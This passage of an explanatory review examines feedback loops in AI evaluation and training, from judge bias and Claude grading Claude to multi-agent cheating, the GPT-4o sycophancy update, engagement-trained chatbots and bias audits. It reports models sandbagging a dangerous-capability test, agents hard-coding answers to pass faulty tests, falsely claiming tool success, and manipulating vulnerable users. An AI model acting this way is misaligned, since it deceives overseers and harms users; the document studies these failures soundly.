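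A low score can mean either that there is no bias or that two judges share one, because the score compares the judges with each other and not with people. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero (−0.1% with Mistral and 1.7% with Qwen), while every pair that included Gemini scored above 16% on average. One explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama rate similar answers highly, in which case the score would be near zero even if both overrated those answers.

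A separate test did use human verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 chose the student's answer over the one people preferred 17.8 percentage points more often than it made the opposite mistake. Rewording the judge's instructions or paraphrasing the answers did not reduce this gap, but adjusting the judge's scores using a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

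Preference leakage is harder to detect than open self-preference, in which a judge favours its own writing. The conflict is obvious when GPT-4 judges GPT-4, but a student model has a different name from the teacher whose outputs it was trained on, and most developers do not disclose which teacher they used. Hiding the models' names from the judges would not help either, because the judges favoured their students without being able to recognise them. When asked whether an answer came from its student, each judge did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did contain traces of their origin, since a small classifier that the researchers trained could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

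Some of those traces are superficial. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on programming and writing. When the researchers sorted the judges' stated reasons, they found less leakage in judgements about completeness than in judgements about fairness, where a developer looking for social harm would most need an impartial judge.

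Leakage rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mixture, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold. The training method also mattered. Copying the teacher's answers gave a score of 23.6%, while preference training on the teacher's choices between answers gave only 5.2%. In the experiments by Roe's group, preference training was the method that made traits grow, but over many rounds.

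Evidence from real leaderboards is more limited. Li and colleagues compared AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. The difference between those gains is a third of a place, which means very little with only four models.

### Claude's part in testing Claude

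Anthropic publishes more than most developers about how it uses its models to test one another. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says that staff used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the system meant to measure it. It also says that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

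Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the risk was small in this case. It believes that models trained with its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Critics reply that the second reason is circular, because part of that evidence came through software the model had helped to repair. That objection is fair, but the first reason does not depend on these tests. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible". It also questions several of the claims behind that conclusion and suspects that similar undetected behaviours exist.

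Both of Anthropic's reasons concern a model that might sabotage its tests, not one that makes an honest mistake. The model that loosened the accessibility test had no hidden goal, so a search for hidden goals would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic also has to recheck its reasons for each version. It later reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

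AI grading can also determine what people see. Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of this, and a researcher read the twenty transcripts or segments that it scored above a low threshold. In one, Mythos Preview had found the answers to a task and built several cheating solutions, then submitted a less accurate one because a perfect score would look suspicious.

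The procedure produced a useful finding, but a person who reads only the flagged transcripts can correct the grader's false alarms but can't find what it missed. If someone had also read a random 100 of the roughly 980 unflagged transcripts and found nothing that should have been flagged, Anthropic could have been fairly confident that the grader had missed no more than about 3% of the unflagged transcripts. The card doesn't describe any such sample for this check.

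Anthropic tests whether its models grade other Claude models too kindly. The grader reads a transcript and rates the safety of the model's behaviour on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, and the difference between the scores measures the favouritism. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, especially after a reminder that it was Claude. Sonnet 4.6 showed a noticeable amount in three of four variants of the test. The difference was under 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and under 0.1 and not significantly different from zero for an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

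These figures are good evidence that the label "Claude" has little effect on the newer graders. They don't measure preference leakage, because a small Claude model wrote all of the transcripts, whichever label they carried. If a grader were lenient towards Claude's habits of reasoning, it would be lenient under both labels, and the subtraction would cancel this out. Anthropic chose this design to keep the graders' ability to recognise their own work from affecting the result.

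That limit became more important with Claude Opus 4.8, whose judges came largely from its own model family. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts so that Anthropic could screen them for worrying behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed the company's written principles. Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training took part in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Critics argue that agreement between such similar models may reflect the family's consistency rather than a correct verdict. Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit Opus 4.7's biases, but treats the self-preference test as evidence that the effect is small, a conclusion the test cannot support for the reason just given.

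In Anthropic's favour, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8, although on fewer scenarios. Anthropic's overall conclusion that catastrophic risks from the model remain low also rests partly on Opus 4.8 being no more capable than Mythos Preview, which does not depend on a judge's assessment of the model's character. Other claims rely more on automation. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited an automated assessment to support its statement that the model's misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

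A judge from a different company would be a partial remedy, since it would not have gone through the same training. It might still have learned from much of the same web text, and so could make the same mistakes. Comparing the judges' errors on cases that people have already decided would show whether it does. Agreement between the judges is not enough to rule this out, because both could be wrong.

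### Cheating that spreads through accepted work

Many products now run groups of *agents* (models that carry out long tasks with tools) that read and build on one another's work. Two studies from November 2026 measured how this affects rule-breaking and checking. The agents worked side by side with fixed weights, and neither study trained a new version on their output, so any conclusion about successive versions is an inference.

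In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. An agent could pass it only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returned the wrong answer whenever the test's input appeared. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated.

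Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of everyone's code from the previous round, in which an automatic check marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Describing this proxy metric was enough to make some agents pursue it against an explicit rule. When agents working alone were given the sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given it.

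Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Besides making cheating seem permitted, the record showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. A check in a pipeline could likewise catch nearly every fault and still leave the faulty examples where later agents would find them.

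Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nothing was labelled "accepted". The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments that changed only the record, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random.

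The effect of a warning depended on its timing. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated in a team where the cheat had no label, compared with 82% where the cheat was already recorded as accepted.

The results on persistence, which matter most for later versions, are mixed. An agent that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. A new model version is more like the fresh agent than the one continuing a conversation, so the habit might largely disappear between versions unless training carries it over, which could happen if a developer collected accepted code as examples of good work.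 Vaid calls it an open problem whether this would cause lasting misalignment.

The effect also varies between models. Four fifths of the agents in the study ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

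Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but researchers at Google DeepMind saw cheating arise unprompted. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 agents that were given a shared knowledge base and 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The cheating began when the agents reached harder, open conjectures. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in a lightweight proof checker, and within 27 minutes the remaining problems had fake proofs. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, but nobody was monitoring the complaints.

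### Teams in which nobody tests the whole

Agents can also let harm through without breaking any rule. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that individually safe agents often do not make a safe group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine copies of the same model, with one manager and eight programmers.

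One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up to save money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for two other Claude models.

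The transcripts suggest *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The manager had divided the program into eight parts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, or to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. In a statistical analysis of all the runs, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers took these three behaviours into account.

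Adding more checkers did not reliably help. The researchers had agents review one another's work, in some runs with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, and the gap mostly remained. In the most reliable arrangement, one agent was responsible for the safety of the finished product and could change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Model pipelines divide work in a similar way, with one model filtering data, another giving rewards and a third grading the result. Each may do its own part correctly while nobody is responsible for the unlabelled web forms.

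The explanation was less well supported in another task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against gaining page views. Teams again did worse on safety, by 12 to 17 points for four of the models but by only 3 for Mythos Preview, which had shown the largest gap on sepsis. Testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the difference in only one model, Opus 4.7. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from how the model performs alone, or from how the same team performs on a different task.

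The agents and the judge were all Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but it was told at the start how many sepsis patients the program had missed. A reader who knows that a program failed may find neglect in the transcript more easily, which would make neglect seem to explain the failure better than it does.

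## Deployed chatbots: developers' accounts and outside audits

A company can train the next version of a chatbot on users' reactions to the current one, and those reactions can also help it decide whether to release the new version. Outsiders can test successive versions but seldom learn how the company made them, so much of the evidence on these feedback loops comes from developers' own accounts.

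### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

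OpenAI had tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. The changes involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main reward takes 14 points off a flattering answer, and each of two new signals adds 9. With only one new signal, the flattering answer still loses 5 points overall, so training discourages it, but with both it gains 4 points, so training encourages it. A developer who tested the signals one at a time would miss the problem.

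The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automatic test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work.

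Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked to the model before release. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later described the decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

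OpenAI then promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even subtle updates. The first promise matters most, because in April the testers had given a useful warning and no rule required the company to act on it.

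### Which part was a loop

The thumbs data formed a feedback loop, because OpenAI used people's reactions to earlier answers to train the new version. The A/B test then counted thumbs again, along with other signs of what users liked, so OpenAI was checking the model partly with the kind of signal it had just trained the model to raise. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably pass.

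The lack of a sycophancy test was an ordinary gap in testing that would have let a sycophantic model through whatever the cause. Even without a feedback loop, a company could also make the mistakes of testing the changes separately and overruling its testers.

OpenAI's account also covers only one pass through the feedback loop. The company added a reward, and the effect appeared in the next release. If the update had stayed in use, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its flattering answers could have trained the next version, but the account doesn't show a bias building up this way.

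OpenAI says that the thumbs "likely" amplified the shift, but it has not published a comparison with a model trained without them, so the size of their contribution is uncertain. At Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested the broader idea that human ratings favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they used an AI grader to score how far answers in three sets of human ratings agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, the two answers were equally agreeable in 52% of comparisons. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, compared with 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a set with raters from five countries.

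This preference is weak, and much of it was for agreement with users who were right. But when Arena users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, their preference for agreement was almost three times as strong as usual. Arena voters rate answers to their own requests, as ChatGPT's users do. Training can also exaggerate a weak preference, just as a tagger that always picks the more likely label turns a two-thirds share into 100%.

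Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on an AI judge's scores, though not on these ratings. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattery, and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge and 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The gap between the two opposed sets of instructions grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions, so the result shows one way sycophancy could arise, but not how common that is.

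Memory had a larger effect. When the researchers placed a short profile of the user directly before the question, wrongful agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although the profiles were synthetic and probably tidier than the memories a chatbot stores.

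OpenAI noticed the problem within days partly because users could see that the chatbot was flattering them. A blind visitor who cannot fill in a web form has no thumbs-down button to report the failure.

The version that OpenAI restored in the rollback may also have been harmful. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. He died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so their claims concern an earlier version. In November 2025 plaintiffs filed seven more lawsuits, claiming that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions, in some cases after the rollback. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Raine's death. If the claims are right, both the old and new versions were harmful, and comparing them could not have revealed the whole problem.

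Some research also examines this kind of harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which reports that sycophantic AI weakens people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Two teams at Meta have published reports on training chatbots from users' reactions, which they did in different ways. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to get more of the heart symbols that users can attach to its messages. Users give only about one heart per thousand messages, but the team chose hearts because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

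The team first trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. It then trained three candidates that differed only in the weight they gave this prediction. All three used the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live A/B test, each candidate answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
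|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model learned this pattern and began to end conversations that the user had not finished. Both candidates trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said goodbye to a person who was typing gibberish.

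Han and colleagues found visible *reward hacking*, meaning behaviour that raises the reward without serving its purpose, only in that last candidate. But the candidate with a weight of 0.1 already showed about 60% of the increase in goodbyes, so a habit can become much more common before any single conversation looks strange.

The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, since a 28% rise means about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The margin of error for the 9.7% rise runs from about 1% to 19%, and should probably be wider because the calculation treats messages from the same person as independent. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment did not measure whether the people in those conversations were better off.

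The team also proposes using the reward model to help decide which versions to release. Across ten earlier versions, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But those versions had not trained on the predictions, and a good proxy can fail once a model trains on it. Han and colleagues recommend combining the reward model with checks of safety, accuracy and helpfulness, since on its own it would mainly reward a positive tone. It also gave lower scores to correct refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to offset the lower scores.

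### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

The second Meta team decided not to use predicted reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built reward models for thumbs, hearts and other signals, and found four problems.

People often ignore a useful clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model trained on thumbs favoured long answers over questions. People also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues write that this reproduces the sycophancy problem found in ChatGPT. Reactions are more frequent in some uses than others, so a reward model can score well by recognising a romantic role-play instead of judging the answer. A user who was already happy may also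 reward a poor reply.

Two of the signals, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, still had a minor role. The team generated several answers to each prompt, used these signals to help rank them, and trained the next version to imitate the best. The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared how engaging the answers were.

The failure of version 12 shows why the team was cautious. Before each release, the team used a reward model to estimate how often the new version's answers beat the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on prompts from the public but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testers. After its release, the number of people engaging barely changed and engagement per person fell by 2.9%. The model had learned to score well on the reward model without getting better for users. The team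 now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Nie's group could detect this failure because it trained the model mainly on annotators' preferences and then tested it on a different measure, what users did. Han and colleagues used hearts for both, training on predicted hearts and then counting hearts.

The 15 versions are also an example of a monitored loop that mostly stayed stable. Unnecessary refusals on internal prompts rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6, then fell to about 20% by version 15. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, then fell after the team changed its training data and its instructions to annotators. Nie and colleagues call the process self-correcting, but people made those corrections in response to unwanted changes in the metrics. Nie and colleagues list no production metric that measures flattery or emotional dependence, and they count a rise in positive sentiment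 from about 45% to 60% of answers as an improvement, though growing flattery might have produced the same figures.

Correcting the reward alone may not stop a habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so emoji could not earn any reward. The average number of emoji per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in each conversation. In a product like this, a previous version of the model wrote many of those messages.

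The reward models also lost accuracy quickly. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 picked the preferred answer in that month's live chats 61% of the time. On the next three batches, from October to December, its accuracy fell to 50 to 51%, about chance. Adding each new batch to the training data raised accuracy on that batch to between 63 and 67%. A company that uses last year's reward model to check this year's chatbot may be getting almost no information from it.

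Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, which was the team's goal. But engagement is itself a proxy, and each A/B test lasted only seven days.

### The few users who reward manipulation

Some of these problems had appeared in simulations five months before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with other language models playing the users, which rated the conversations, and the researchers used the ratings to train the next version.

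In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated user could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. Both behaviors emerged within a few rounds, although the model had started with ordinary safety training.

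At first, every user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only some users reward it, in one case just 2%. The model learned to recognise those users from hints in their background and manipulate them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This earned the most reward, since most users would have punished the manipulation.

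An average would hide most of this harm. If a model mistreated all of the vulnerable 2% of users and nobody else, its overall rate of bad behaviour would be only 2%. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training improved test scores more than behaviour. Using AI judges to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

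The simulation made targeting easier than it might be in practice, because the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write hints that the vulnerable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and real people may reveal less. The two Meta reports do not describe such targeting, but neither breaks down its results by how vulnerable the users were, so it could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A habit that spread across versions

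The best-documented loop between released versions involves metaphors about goblins and other creatures. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to let people choose among several default personalities, and it later offered one called Nerdy. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to creature metaphors when it trained the model for this personality.

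The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting. The Deep Feed (2026), summarising OpenAI's account, describes a loop in which the rewarded style entered the examples used for later training. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that OpenAI and some users noticed a bigger increase after GPT-5.4, and that this led the company to find the cause. GPT-5.5 also showed a preference for goblins in early tests.

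Two thirds of the goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic that used the Nerdy personality, a rate about 78 times that of other traffic. This gave OpenAI a strong clue. It then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned the creatures with similar ones that did not. One reward signal consistently scored the outputs with creatures higher, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*.

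OpenAI noticed the sycophantic update in about three days, but mentions of goblins increased over several releases before it found the cause. No test score had dropped, and a single mention in an answer was harmless. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count. A slight tendency to describe nurses as women could spread in the same way, and nobody could find it by searching for one odd word.

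### Do released versions become more biased?

Outside auditors can look for such trends by giving successive versions the same test. Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked 12 models to invent "diverse user profiles" with eight traits each, and collected 10,000 profiles from each model. They then measured how strongly four of the traits (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) predicted the other four (social class, education, occupation and main interest).

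Their measure is Cramér's *V*, which is 0 when two traits are unrelated and 1 when they are as closely linked as possible:

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × *d*)).

Here *n* is the number of profiles, χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the combinations of traits differ from what chance would produce, and *d* is one less than the number of categories in the trait with fewer categories. For example, if 30 of 50 women and 20 of 50 men are nurses, and the rest are engineers, *V* is 0.2. Cao and colleagues rescale the result so that anything above 1 counts as very high bias. The table gives the average of their scores for each of five OpenAI models, in order of release.

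| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.26 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Ethnicity | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.06 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

Bias fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting level. The exception was gender bias, which rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and changed little afterwards. Adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes did not significantly reduce bias in the newer models tested.

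Because *V* has no direction, a model that overcorrects a stereotype gets a high score, as does one that reproduces it. GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models gave an average of 3.7% of lesbian characters jobs in IT, compared with 10.2% of heterosexual ones. GPT-5 gave 22% of lesbian characters such jobs, more than the GPT-5 family's average of 16.7% for heterosexual ones. Another limitation is that all the profiles were in English and came from nearly the same request.

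A second audit suggests the opposite. In *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, Bosnjakovic (2026) asked 18 models to fill a blank in short passages by choosing from five options, which ranged from showing a trait least to showing it most. Most of the traits were faults, such as deferring to authority or treating weak and well-supported claims as equal. Bosnjakovic then compared an older and a newer generation of models from each of four companies.

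| Older and newer model | Comparisons in which the newer one scored lower |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| Grok 3 Mini and Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |
| Total | 26 of 30 |

The 30 comparisons are not independent, because they come from only four pairs of models and several of the traits are kinds of sycophancy, so a model that improves on one will often improve on the others. If the comparisons were independent coin tosses, the newer model would do better in 26 or more of them about three times in 100,000. By chance alone, it would do better in all four pairs one time in 16. Some of the improvements were also tiny. Between the two Claude models, the score for one kind of sycophancy fell from 1.36 to 1.32 on a scale of 1 to 5.

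Smaller updates showed no trend. Between releases of the same generation, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the newer model scored lower in 12 of 22 comparisons. If a feedback loop were strengthening these faults at every release, more of the scores should have risen, unless something else was keeping them down.

From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, bias rose in one audit and faults became less common in the other. Both results can be right, because the first audit measured links between social traits and the second mostly measured sycophancy and poor judgement. Companies may also have worked harder on sycophancy after April 2025, which would fit these results, but neither audit tested this.

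In their July 2026 commentary, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji make the much stronger claim that biases compound, so that each new model has them "more deeply than the last". They describe a loop in which a biased model influences human decisions, those decisions enter the text and feedback that companies collect, and the next model learns from them.

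Part of this has experimental support. The commentary cites hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues, in which participants copied a moderately biased model's racial preferences almost exactly and resisted only when the bias was extreme. It also cites several studies in which later models were more biased than earlier ones. But it presents no new data, and none of the evidence it describes shows a bias passing from people's decisions into a later model's training.

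Safety training can teach a model to reject prejudice when asked about it directly, but the model may still make prejudiced choices when nobody mentions the subject. Hofmann and colleagues found that several models described African Americans favourably but assigned worse jobs and harsher sentences to people whose text was in African American English. Tests that ask openly about prejudice could therefore show progress while hidden bias grows.

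The profiles in Cao's audit are an indirect test of this kind, and the rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 fits the claim. The fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o contradicts it, and so does the score of GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, which was 0.71, the same as GPT-4's. The gap between GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, so a model's size and design may matter more than its place in the sequence. According to Bosnjakovic's evidence, sycophancy has mostly been falling. Some biases in some product lines have grown, but the phrase "each new model" is too strong.

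Neither audit can show whether a feedback loop caused these changes. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI changed the design, the training data and the reward signals, and any of these could have raised the scores. Cao and colleagues warn that biased profiles could enter later training sets as synthetic data, but they did not test whether this had happened. A falling score doesn't rule out a loop either, because safety training may be reducing a bias faster than the loop increases it. Bosnjakovic also says that the differences between companies don't support any conclusion about what caused them.

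To identify a loop, someone would have to train two versions that are identical except that only one learned from its predecessor's outputs or users' reactions to them. Without that experiment, training records still help. OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the outputs from training and the reward for each one, whereas Cao's team had only the finished models' answers.

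## Hospital prediction models: accuracy that conceals harm

Feedback loops are easiest to follow in medicine because hospitals record what happens to each patient, whereas it is hard to tell from a finished chatbot how it acquired its habits. Hospitals use models to predict outcomes such as death or loss of kidney function, and a prediction is useful only if it can change the patient's treatment. The treatment then changes the outcome, which enters the patient's record, and developers use these records to test the model and train its successor. These predictions are deliberately performative, in Perdomo's sense.

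The loop's effect depends on how doctors respond to a forecast of a poor outcome. If they withhold treatment, the forecast tends to come true and the model looks accurate. If they treat the patient more intensively and succeed, the forecast turns out wrong and the model looks worse than it is.

### A better score and ten more deaths

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. Experts advise treating fewer of them because of the side effects. The centre uses its old records to build a model that predicts who will live another six months. It then gives radiotherapy only to the patients with the best forecasts, for whom the treatment seems most worth the side effects.

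The model bases its forecasts on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get a worse forecast and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would help and gives it to those who gain nothing from it.

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect on the model's score. The centre has 50 patients with fast-growing tumours and 50 with slow-growing tumours. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months either way.

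| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy for good forecasts only |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| All survivors | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC, a standard measure of how well a medical model separates patients, is here the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that for a model that makes only two forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the good forecast and the share of the dead who had the bad one. At first both shares are 30 out of 50, so the AUC is 0.60. Later they are 30 out of 40 and 40 out of 60, which average 0.71. The AUC rises because the ten additional deaths are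 all among patients with the bad forecast.

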